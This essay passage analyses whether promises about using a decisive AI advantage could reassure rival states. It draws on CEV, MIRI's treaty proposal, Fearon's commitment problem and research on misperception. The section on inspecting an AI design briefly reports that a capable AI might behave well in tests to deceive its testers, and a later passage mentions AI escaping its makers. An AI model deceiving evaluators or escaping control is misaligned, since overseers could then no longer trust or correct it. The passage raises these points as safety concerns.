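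A gentle act may also look threatening from abroad. In Arbital's example, 50 copied researchers work at 10,000 times normal speed, so each would do about 27 years of work in a day. This would not interfere with a rival's property, but the researchers would have time to study both alignment and missile defence, and the rival could not tell which they were working on.

In June 2022, Critch proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the world could instead change direction through many acts by many people and institutions. This would be harder to coordinate than a single pivotal act but would not require such extreme risks. A rival could also take part in such a process rather than only being the target of a pivotal act.

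### An AI that would serve everyone

Yudkowsky had tried much earlier to design an AI that nobody would have reason to fight over. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to apply the same idea to all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes largely agreed, and it would need more agreement to steer the world towards one particular future than to rule one out. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut itself down safely.

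Yudkowsky thought that the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. If building the AI gave them no extra influence over what it did, others would have less reason to fight them for the job. In 2004 he tested this on the hardest rivals he could think of, imagining cautious al-Qaeda programmers who asked themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, so they would need advice that he might accept and that they could follow themselves. Yudkowsky thought they would settle on consulting the considered wishes of the whole world. They could agree because they expected a wiser humanity to embrace Islam, while the American could expect it to embrace something else.

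China's people would benefit from this design. They outnumber Americans by about four to one, so their wishes would carry about four times the weight. But the leaders of the Communist Party would have no more influence than the same number of farmers. A commenter on the later Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* makes a similar point about the people who build and regulate AI. Equal votes would reduce the influence of nearly all of them, which is unlikely to prevent conflict if they are the people able to start it. The commenter thought a plan for peace would give each party enough influence that it had no reason to defect. The entry's main defence is that "everyone now alive" is a simple place to stop, and that any other rule would invite endless argument. That may be true, but governments rarely give up power for the sake of simplicity.

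Bostrom's "common good principle", from his 2014 book, asks for much less. It is a moral norm that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by promising to share any annual profits above, say, a trillion dollars equally among everyone. States could agree that if one country's output ever exceeded 90 percent of the world's, everyone would share the excess. (A country with 89 percent would owe nothing.)

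Bostrom wanted people to adopt the norm early, while nobody knew who would win and everyone had a reason to insure against losing. As of late 2026, the United States has led for years, so it has less reason to insure itself. He also argued that most people would prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so self-interest favors sharing. Great powers care a great deal about rank, however, and Bostrom acknowledged an exception for those who do, because no amount of wealth can put everyone first.

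### Whether a rival could check the design

Suppose that an American laboratory announced that its AI would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, and invited Chinese inspectors to look. The later Arbital page leaves this job to a project's second powerful AI, because it is too complicated for the first, which should carry out a simpler pivotal act. The inspectors would first notice that China would therefore lose its power before it could see whether the promise was kept. Arbital recognizes this difficulty and suggests setting up mechanisms now to hold the later builders to their word.

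The inspectors would then have to find out what the AI was pursuing. Yudkowsky warned that calling a process an extrapolation of Fred's wishes does not make it one. In his example, a programmer could use the same name for a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and *AGI Ruin* gives several reasons why good behavior in tests proves little. Developers must test the system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and some faults may appear only when it is stronger. A capable AI might also behave well to deceive its testers. The builders face these problems too, but inspectors would also have to worry that the laboratory had shown them one model and meant to run another.

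Rivals might instead ask to see the predicted result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the future the AI had predicted and answer only yes or no. He worried that a good future might still horrify the judge, as modern America would have horrified most Americans of 1800. Arbital adds that builders who look at the result may be tempted to override it, while those who don't may miss a fatal mistake. A second judge, appointed by Beijing and with an equal veto, would give China real assurance. But that judge would presumably reject any future without the Communist Party, so the AI might never run.

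The later design does include a veto, but it belongs to the project's contributors. The AI would work out what they would want on reflection, and use that to accept or reject the plan it had drawn from everyone's wishes. After a rejection, it would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. A second rejection would shut it down. Arbital gives a serious reason for the veto, which is that most of humanity might approve of creating artificial people and mistreating them. But a country outside the project would find that its people had an equal vote, while the project's supporters could also reject the result.

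### MIRI's turn to an international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the 2004 paper under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. It later moved away from the idea that one careful group could solve the problem for everyone. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) said it had changed its strategy in 2023. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from malicious or careless users. Its communications plan aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

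MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. That explanation does not mention Critch's worry about frightening competitors. A pivotal act requires a powerful aligned AI, which nobody will have if alignment isn't solved in time. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that MIRI's Rob Bensinger also rejected the race that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win. Bensinger instead proposed that Washington lead an international alliance to stop the technology.

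The result was the draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025, which still allows the use of force. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories must help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence elsewhere, including sanctions and asset restrictions. If nothing else works, states may carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing it. A country outside the treaty could therefore still lose its data centres, though to a military strike rather than to nanotechnology.

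A rival would have some reason to prefer this to a pivotal act. Governments would be using force under published rules, and they would have given up superintelligence themselves, so stopping the rival would not give them a decisive advantage in AI. MIRI thinks Beijing might agree to negotiate, and in October 2026 it updated a memo collecting Chinese statements since 2017 in favor of global AI governance. Before signing, though, Beijing would want to know who would use force against an American data centre that broke the rules.

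## Why a sincere promise may not reassure a rival who would lose all power

Nobody could make a country with a decisive advantage keep its word, and the leader and the rival would both know this beforehand. Political scientists have long studied a similar situation as a cause of war. The puzzle is that war destroys things both sides want, so both should almost always prefer some deal to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes two players who can either agree how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both players do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

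Fearon finds two good explanations of why rational states fight. They may misjudge each other because they hide their strength or resolve in the hope of better terms. Or they may see a deal that both would like, but know that one of them will have reason to break it later. In Fearon's version of this second explanation, the commitment problem, states can fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants and neither is especially greedy. A state whose power is growing will be able to demand more next year than it can today, and it cannot bind itself not to do so. Fearon concludes that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it never expects an invasion.

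Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the stronger position to demand more. The result was the Winter War, which Fearon thinks both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the mechanism Fearon described also underlies preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategic territory. In each case, one side's power is about to grow sharply and quickly. The rising side can try to keep the peace by handing over what it has now and promising more later. But it can hand over only what it has, and its rival won't believe a promise that the rising side will accept less later than it could then take by force. If what the rising side can hand over now and credibly promise for later is worth less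 than the rival expects to win by fighting today, the rival fights. Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and went to war after it had become more confident about them.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the leader and the rival divide one unit of value every year, forever. Each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on (economists call 0.9 the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The rival can act now for a 50 percent chance of winning everything, and that chance is worth 5. It loses 1 by acting, whether or not it wins, so acting is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

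If the rival waits a year, the leader gains its AI advantage and the rival's chance of winning falls to 5 percent. A fight would then be worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the rival, so a self-interested leader would have no reason to give it anything from then on. Such a leader can credibly offer at most this year's whole unit, worth 1, which is not enough because fighting now is worth 4 to the rival. Both sides would have preferred a binding agreement that gave the rival, for example, 45 percent of every year's unit. The rival would then have 4.5 and the leader 5.5, and each would do better than by fighting.

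Suppose waiting cuts the rival's chance only to 45 percent. A fight next year would still be worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so even a selfish leader would have to leave the rival that much. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than acting, so peace holds. With these numbers, peace fails if waiting would cut the chance below about 43 percent.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rival's chance fell from 50 to 5 percent over nine years, by five points a year, the leader could offer enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. The leader would have to start by giving up about 85 percent of the first year's unit, but the rival would never have reason to act. The rival would still end up powerless, so a peaceful outcome in this model need not be good for the weaker side. Plans that expect AI to speed up its own development describe a fast shift, which is more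 dangerous because the leader has little time to make such offers.

### How much trust would be enough

So far we have assumed that the leader is selfish. A benevolent leader might hand over this year's unit, as a selfish one would, but then give the rival half of everything forever. The total value of that half is 5 as of next year, or 4.5 in today's terms. If the rival is unsure which kind of leader it faces, waiting is worth 1 plus 4.5 times the probability that the leader is benevolent. Waiting is at least as good as acting, which is worth 4, only if that probability is at least 3 ÷ 4.5, or 67 percent.

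The table shows how the figure changes if promises may not last or if acting is more expensive. In the rows with successor risk, each year after the first year of sharing carries a 5 percent chance that a new leader permanently stops paying.

| Cost of acting now | Successor risk | Value of acting now | How likely the rival must think benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 67% |
| 1 | 5% a year | 4 | 97% |
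| 3 | none | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 5% a year | 2 | 32% |

A 5 percent annual risk that a promise will lapse, which is not a cynical estimate, amounts to a chance of nearly one in five over a four-year presidential term. It reduces the value of the benevolent leader's half share from 4.5 to about 3.1, so the rival must be almost certain of the present leader's goodwill to hold back. If the risk is above about 5.6 percent a year, the rival would do better to act even if it knew the leader was sincere.

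Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this kind of analysis to an American AI advantage and call the danger of changed intentions the "type shift" problem. In their model, the rival considers the probability that a restrained leader will turn aggressive by the time it has its advantage. The rival holds off only if that probability is no greater than the loss it would suffer from a preventive war divided by the loss it would suffer if the leader crushed it. If being crushed would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance. Elections are one source of the risk, but the same officials may also want more as dominance comes within reach. Their past restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with that much power, since nobody has ever held it.

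Reassuring gestures have a related weakness. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a war before its advantage arrives. It would therefore be willing to make the same sacrifices to reassure its rivals.

The cost of acting strongly affects whether a rival acts, even though it has nothing to do with the leader's character. When that cost is 3, a rival that thinks the leader is probably lying will still wait. This helps keep the peace, but planners could easily misread it as trust. A rival may wait only because acting costs too much, so its inaction would not show that it believed the promise.

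### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that the rival knows a decisive shift is coming. Patell and Guest think a real rival would doubt whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. These doubts can keep the peace even without trust. In the example, a rival that was sure the leader was selfish would still wait if it thought the shift could happen on only one occasion, with a probability below about 17 percent.

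People who apply Fearon's theory to AI disagree about the risk of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, draws on Fearon's article to argue that war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence. Fearon himself is less worried. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear attack. Even a country with excellent missile defences would have to stop its enemies from smuggling in small bombs, and governments have had little success in keeping out drugs. If he is right, the sudden jump in military power that creates the commitment problem may never come.

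But the rival has to act on what it believes, and the facts may not be clear in time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Another chapter of the RAND volume warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers took years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that stabilized their rivalry.

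The model also treats each country as a single person. Powell shows that a faction in office may choose a war its country would do better to avoid, if winning would improve the faction's chance of staying in office. The Communist Party's leaders might be such a faction, since they could expect to lose their positions under a foreign leader's terms.

Finally, the rival in the example can only act or wait, and it wins or loses everything. Real governments can take smaller steps, such as sabotage. The example also leaves out the risk that AI escapes its makers. This risk would make waiting less attractive, but a rival that fought, won and then built its own AI would face it too.

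### Why a permanent advantage removes the usual enforcement

States keep many promises without a court to enforce them, because they expect to deal with each other again. A government that breaks a trade agreement this year may face tariffs next year. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show when this stops working. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. The threat of later retaliation would give each a good reason to behave, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so expecting to be neighbours for many years doesn't make either of them safe.

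In the worked example, too, a selfish leader had to keep paying while the rival had a 45 percent chance of winning, because the rival could still hurt it. Once that chance fell to 5 percent, the threat was gone and the leader had no selfish reason to pay. The rival's remaining strength had been enforcing the deal, and a permanent decisive advantage would remove that strength.

Reputation might also give a leader a reason to keep its promise, since breaking it would lose the good opinion of its own citizens and of other countries. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for cheating an adversary, particularly if the United States profited. Other countries could penalize the leader only if it still needed something from them. And if AI made the leader's economy grow enormously, sums that look large today might look trivial. Reputation would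 still matter somewhat, because a leader might prefer to be admired for sharing its wealth than to rule as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest think this concern is probably too weak to make a promise credible by itself.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when survival is at stake. That claim is probably too strong. A commitment that made betrayal only somewhat less likely could still change the decision of a rival that was nearly indifferent about whether to act, especially if acting had serious downsides.

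Whether a promise reassures a rival depends largely on how permanent the leader's advantage would be. If the rival expects to catch up within ten years, the leader has reason to treat it decently in the meantime, and the leader's restraint needs to last only that long. A rival that kept a nuclear arsenal could also enforce a promise not to invade, but it could hardly enforce a promise to share profits by threatening to destroy a city.

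Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive advantage as a possible move from anarchy to hierarchy. In Fearon's theory, states face commitment problems because no higher authority can enforce their agreements. A country with a decisive advantage could become such an authority, and might settle disputes between other countries well. But it would also be the judge in any dispute over whether it had kept its own promises.

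### The objection to being ruled at all

A rival government that was certain of getting half of everything might still object to someone else making the decisions. This objection is easy to confuse with a fear of harm, because a rival may express either one by saying that it does not trust the leader. Better evidence of the leader's goodwill would reduce only the fear of harm.

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think the objection to being ruled is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master is kind and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and one who learns to please the master becomes freer still. Many people find that conclusion absurd. The entry also describes a colony that its imperial rulers neglect. After independence,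 the colony's own government may interfere with people's lives more than the empire did, but few would say that the nation had become less free. The master and the empire both have the power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop this idea, calls the alternative freedom as non-domination. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he explains it as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". A leader with a decisive advantage could interfere in every other country's affairs. Its kindness would make those countries better off, but they would still depend on its choice to stay kind.

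Since William Paley in 1785, critics have argued that non-domination is just a more obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, a good enough guarantee of the leader's kindness would answer the whole objection. Pettit replies that a person with an exceptionally kind master may be quite secure but still has a master. The republican remedy is to limit either the master's power or other people's dependence on it, because making him a better person is not enough. This is a problem for planners who offer their own good values as the main reassurance.

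The worked example can include this objection. Suppose the rival counts being ruled as a loss of 0.4 a year, whether it loses a fight or accepts a kind leader's terms. Acting now is then worth 2 and waiting only 1.9, even if the rival is certain of the leader's kindness and expects it to last forever. This loss is large, nearly as much as the half share is worth, but people have fought long wars of independence when less than half of everything was at stake.

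The idea is harder to apply to governments, since some of them dominate their own people. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit argues that no people should be dominated by other states or by their own, and that only states that represent their people can claim this protection from foreign powers. By that standard, the Chinese Communist Party would have a weak claim, and a planner could say that the Party already dominates the Chinese people.

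In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) rejects Pettit's restriction. Gädeke argues that dominating any state also dominates its people, because it takes away their basic power to decide what kind of state they will have, and that a foreign power cannot justify this by promising to make individuals freer. The argument seems especially strong against a permanent advantage, because Chinese citizens have some chance, however small, of one day changing or replacing the Party, but would have no chance of removing a foreign power that nobody could ever overtake.

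For similar reasons, Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, questions the habit of sorting dominant states into benevolent and coercive ones. Calling a state benevolent because others largely consent to its leadership can hide how it coerces them. If a country accepted US leadership because it had no alternative, officials in Washington might still see it as a satisfied partner.

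The leader's own citizens might have the same complaint. In his chapter for RAND, Fearon concludes that if AI could give its owner almost unlimited power, racing for it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

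## Why planners assume their good intentions are obvious

People who make a promise may not see why a rival doubts it, even when the rival has sound reasons. The British historian Herbert Butterfield explained why in *History and Human Relations* (1951). You know that you mean the other party no harm, but you forget that he "cannot see the inside of your mind" and so can never be as sure of your intentions as you are. You also feel your own fear of him vividly, while his fear of you makes little sense to you. Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this. John Herz, who had just named the security dilemma, was more hopeful and thought that adversaries could learn to recognize the fear behind behavior that looked hostile.

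### How a rival's fear becomes evidence against it

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described how leaders who take their own peacefulness for granted come to see a frightened rival as an aggressive one. They reason roughly as follows:

1. We are arming only to protect ourselves.
2. The other side can see that.
3. It therefore has nothing to fear from us, unless it is planning aggression.
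4. It is protesting and arming anyway.
5. So it must be planning aggression.

The second step causes the trouble. If it were true, the conclusion would be quite reasonable.

American officials reasoned this way in public in 1949, when a Senate committee held hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that the treaty targeted armed aggression and not any particular country. Any nation that felt threatened by it, he added, should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On that view the Soviet Union could not object to NATO without incriminating itself. (Before 1914, Winston Churchill and the diplomat Eyre Crowe had been just as confident of British motives.)

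An invented example shows how much the second step matters. Suppose a planner initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is aggressive, and a 90 percent chance that an aggressive rival would respond to the planner's build-up with a build-up of its own. The planner assumes that a peaceful rival would see it had nothing to fear and would respond only 10 percent of the time. If the rival responds, the planner should think it 79 percent likely to be aggressive, and after a second response, 97 percent. Another planner starts with the same estimates but realizes that a peaceful rival might well be frightened, and would respond 60 percent of the time. That planner should reach 39 percent after the first response and 49 percent after the second. Both planners reason correctly from the same events, and their conclusions differ only because they made different assumptions about how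 a peaceful rival would respond.

The rival can reason in the same way about the planner. In 1961 Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking American psychologist, reported after a visit to the Soviet Union that the Soviet picture of America was curiously like the American picture of the Soviets. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, finds the same pattern between the United States and China. Each side thinks it is benevolent and transparent and expects its good intentions to be obvious, though some Chinese observers wonder whether Americans really believe what they say about themselves.

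### What psychologists have found

People overestimate how well others can read them. *The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) tested this in three sets of studies. In one, students answered questions in front of each other, and one of them had to lie in each round. The liars expected about half of the others to catch them, but only about a quarter did. In another, people tried to keep a straight face while tasting drinks, some of them foul, and overestimated how many observers would spot the bad ones. The paper attributes these errors to people starting from their own strong experience of a feeling and not adjusting enough for the fact that others don't share it.

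These people were hiding something, whereas a benevolent planner wants to be understood. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) studied a closer case, experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences, and found that they also overestimated how much their partners had understood. Other researchers have since found the illusion among nervous public speakers, so the evidence does not come from a single team. But none of these people had to convey anything as complicated as what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

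People also read character into behavior that circumstances explain. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favor). When the students believed that the writer had chosen a side freely, they put the writer of the pro-Castro essay at about 60 and the writer of the anti-Castro essay at about 17. When they believed that an instructor had assigned the side, they still put the two writers at 44 and 23, although an assigned essay is almost no evidence of its writer's opinion.

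This finding has replicated very well. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published studies with participants in dozens of countries, found a strong effect. But explaining how leaders misjudge rivals requires a further claim, that people attribute their own acts to circumstances and other people's to character. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of that claim and found an average difference close to zero, although the difference did appear for bad behavior. A rival's arms build-up looks like bad behavior to the country it worries, so the claim may still hold in this case, but it is much narrower than textbooks used to suggest.

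People can also like a proposal less because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israel had written. They liked it less when told it came from the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks reacted similarly to their own dovish government, judging a proposal attributed to it to be bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians.

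An American survey from the 1980s suggests how large the effect can be. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked people about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Of those told it came from Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Group discussion does not seem to reduce reactive devaluation. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues reported three large experiments on it and two other biases that make people more hawkish. Groups were as susceptible as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

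Marking down a rival's proposal is not always a mistake, though. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that someone who is unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably learn something from an opponent's support for it. A Chinese official who reads an American plan for sharing the benefits of AI knows that its authors expect to benefit from it. The official may be wrong to conclude that China would do badly, just as the Israelis in the first study were suspicious of terms their own government had been willing to offer. But it would be unfair to call the suspicion irrational, and better wording would not remove it.

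### Experiments with Chinese and American respondents

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States in 2016 and published the results in 2024. Respondents judged the two countries' motives in two imaginary confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. According to Abbe, Americans and Chinese both saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other's as offensive. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

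That difference is surprising given research on culture, which Abbe also reviews. In many studies, East Asians consider more of the circumstances behind someone's behavior than Americans do, and in some they are better at taking another person's point of view. In one experiment, participants had to move objects at the request of someone who could not see all of them. About 65 percent of the Americans asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once, compared with one Chinese participant, who did so once. If such habits carried over to world politics, Chinese respondents should have been more charitable than Americans. One possible reason they were not is that in 2016 they were judging a stronger country, while the Americans were judging a weaker one.

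The researchers also tried the usual remedy, asking some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate because they took the step as a sign of weakness. Abbe describes a similar result from a money game with students in Zhejiang. Taking a partner's perspective made them send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. People who consider an opponent's point of view evidently also consider how the opponent might take advantage of them.

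Other remedies have done little better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, whether offensive arms can be distinguished from defensive ones, and the fear each side causes the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

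Part of the difficulty may be that people who try to imagine someone else's fear often imagine the wrong one. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked half of a sample of 839 Americans what harm they feared from either climate change or illegal immigration, and asked the other half to guess what people worried about the issue would say. Guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. The others were less likely to give a plausible answer than someone answering at random, although their wrong answers suggested they were trying. Political affiliation did not account for the difference. An American who thinks American power is harmless could therefore try hard to understand why Beijing fears it and still get the reasons wrong.

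These were ordinary citizens, and leaders have more experience and better information. But Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair testing the same thing on political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. Opinion has also changed since 2016. Abbe cites polls in which the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and suspects that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did.

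### Reagan's surprise

Reagan came to office in 1981 believing that the Soviet Union was aggressive and that the United States had to rearm. That year the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a secret worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Relations were especially bad in 1983. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a plan for a missile shield. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO staffs practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

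On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the United States ought to tell them nobody had any such intention. He then asked what they had that anyone would want. He had noticed their fear, but still seemed to think that stating America's good intentions would do a lot to remove it.

In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), Reagan wrote that many people at the top of the Soviet system had been genuinely afraid of America. "Perhaps this shouldn't have surprised me, but it did." He had always felt that America's deeds made it clear to anyone that Americans were a moral people who used their power only for good. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably warmer speech about the Soviet Union, and from 1985 he negotiated seriously with Gorbachev. It is hard to say how much Able Archer contributed to this change,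 because Reagan had also recently watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that depressed him, and sat through a briefing on America's own nuclear war plans.

Historians and intelligence officers still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. In May 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that much of the alarm was propaganda. A presidential advisory board criticized that judgment in a 1990 report, made public only in 2015, which concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles, drawing on archives from the former Soviet bloc, argued that the war scare was largely a myth, because Soviet-bloc intelligence had followed the exercise and understood what it was. Documents that the American government released the next year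 supported the view that the fear was real, and included reports that Soviet air units had prepared to load nuclear bombs.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad reported alarming signs because Moscow demanded them, even though they didn't believe in the danger. Their reports are therefore weak evidence of whether an attack looked likely, but somebody in Moscow had thought the possibility serious enough to order the KGB's search.

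The dispute is mostly about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack that November. Reagan was surprised more broadly that they could think the United States capable of attacking first. Even if Miles is right about the exercise, Reagan may still have been right that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

### What a rival can know about intentions

Even if a leader understands all of this and wants to be believed, the rival still has to decide which evidence to look at. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used government archives to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union, and how the Reagan administration judged Gorbachev. She found that leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions from face-to-face meetings, and on whatever fitted their existing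 beliefs. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they knew how to count. Neither group relied consistently on costly signals, meaning actions that a hostile state would lose too much by faking, although political scientists had expected these to matter most.

Personal impressions can be informative, but they are unreliable. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Reagan also formed a favorable impression of Gorbachev by meeting him, and was right. If Chinese officials behave like the ones Yarhi-Milo studied, Xi Jinping's view of American intentions will depend heavily on his meetings with American presidents, while his intelligence services count data centres, which look the same whether or not their owners mean well.

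Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks no evidence would be good enough to establish another state's intentions. He argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that intentions exist only in the minds of a few people, who have reasons to hide them. Outsiders must infer them from visible evidence such as speeches, weapons or a country's form of government, but a hostile state could produce nearly all the same evidence as a peaceful one. Even a correct reading may be out of date in a few years. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma, which almost always makes them compete.

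Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd replied to the earlier article in *International Security*. They accept that a state can never be certain of a rival's intentions, but they don't think it needs to be. A government can estimate how likely a rival is to be hostile, act differently at 20 percent than at 60, and lower the estimate when the rival does something a hostile state probably wouldn't. Kydd's main example in his work on trust is Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning to attack western Europe would hardly have done that, and Western governments revised their opinions. Kydd has also argued that open debate in a democracy helps outsiders learn its intentions. That is probably true, although outsiders who follow the American debate about AI will find people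 who want dominance as well as people who don't.

Experiments suggest that reassurance is possible but harder than Glaser and Kydd's theory implies. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory study, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, players who meant no harm convinced each other of it less often than the theory predicts, and their success depended on how much trust there was to begin with. In three 2016 experiments by Quek, summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, players with a strong resolve to fight were more likely to accept a loss to show it, but their opponents did not back down as the signalers had expected. Those signals were threats rather than promises, but the senders, like Gilovich's liars, overestimated how easily others could read them.

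Glaser and Kydd have the stronger general argument, since governments plainly do change their minds about one another. But Rosato's conclusion may be closer to the truth for a decisive AI advantage. A state that can recover from a mistake may cooperate with a rival it thinks is 60 percent likely to be friendly. Where the commitment problem is severe, a state might need to be almost certain, so one that reasons as Kydd recommends could still act as Rosato predicts. Gorbachev's cuts also signaled good intentions by giving up strength, and a leader who wants to keep a decisive advantage cannot do that without giving up part of the plan.

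### When the fear is correct, or a pretence

Butterfield's account best fits two states that both want only to be safe. But a rival may be afraid because it has understood the other side quite well. In 1983, for example, Soviet leaders had some grounds for worry. Reagan did not intend to attack, but he was making an attack easier. American ships and aircraft had been probing the edges of Soviet territory for two years, and the new Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach parts of the Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

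The objection applies even more strongly to plans for a decisive AI advantage. If the Chinese Communist Party fears that it could lose power because of Amodei's original entente strategy, it has read his essay correctly, so a planner who explained how kindly the coalition would behave would not be correcting a misunderstanding.

A government may also feign or exaggerate fear. In 1983 Moscow wanted western Europeans to reject the new American missiles, and talk of war helped its case. In 1939 Hitler complained that Britain was encircling Germany while he prepared to invade Poland. Jervis took this danger seriously and set his spiral model beside an opposite one, based on deterrence. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on his book, misperception leads to war in both models. Leaders in the spiral model threaten a frightened state and are surprised when it becomes more hostile, while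 those in the deterrence model don't expect an aggressive state to respond to concessions by demanding more.

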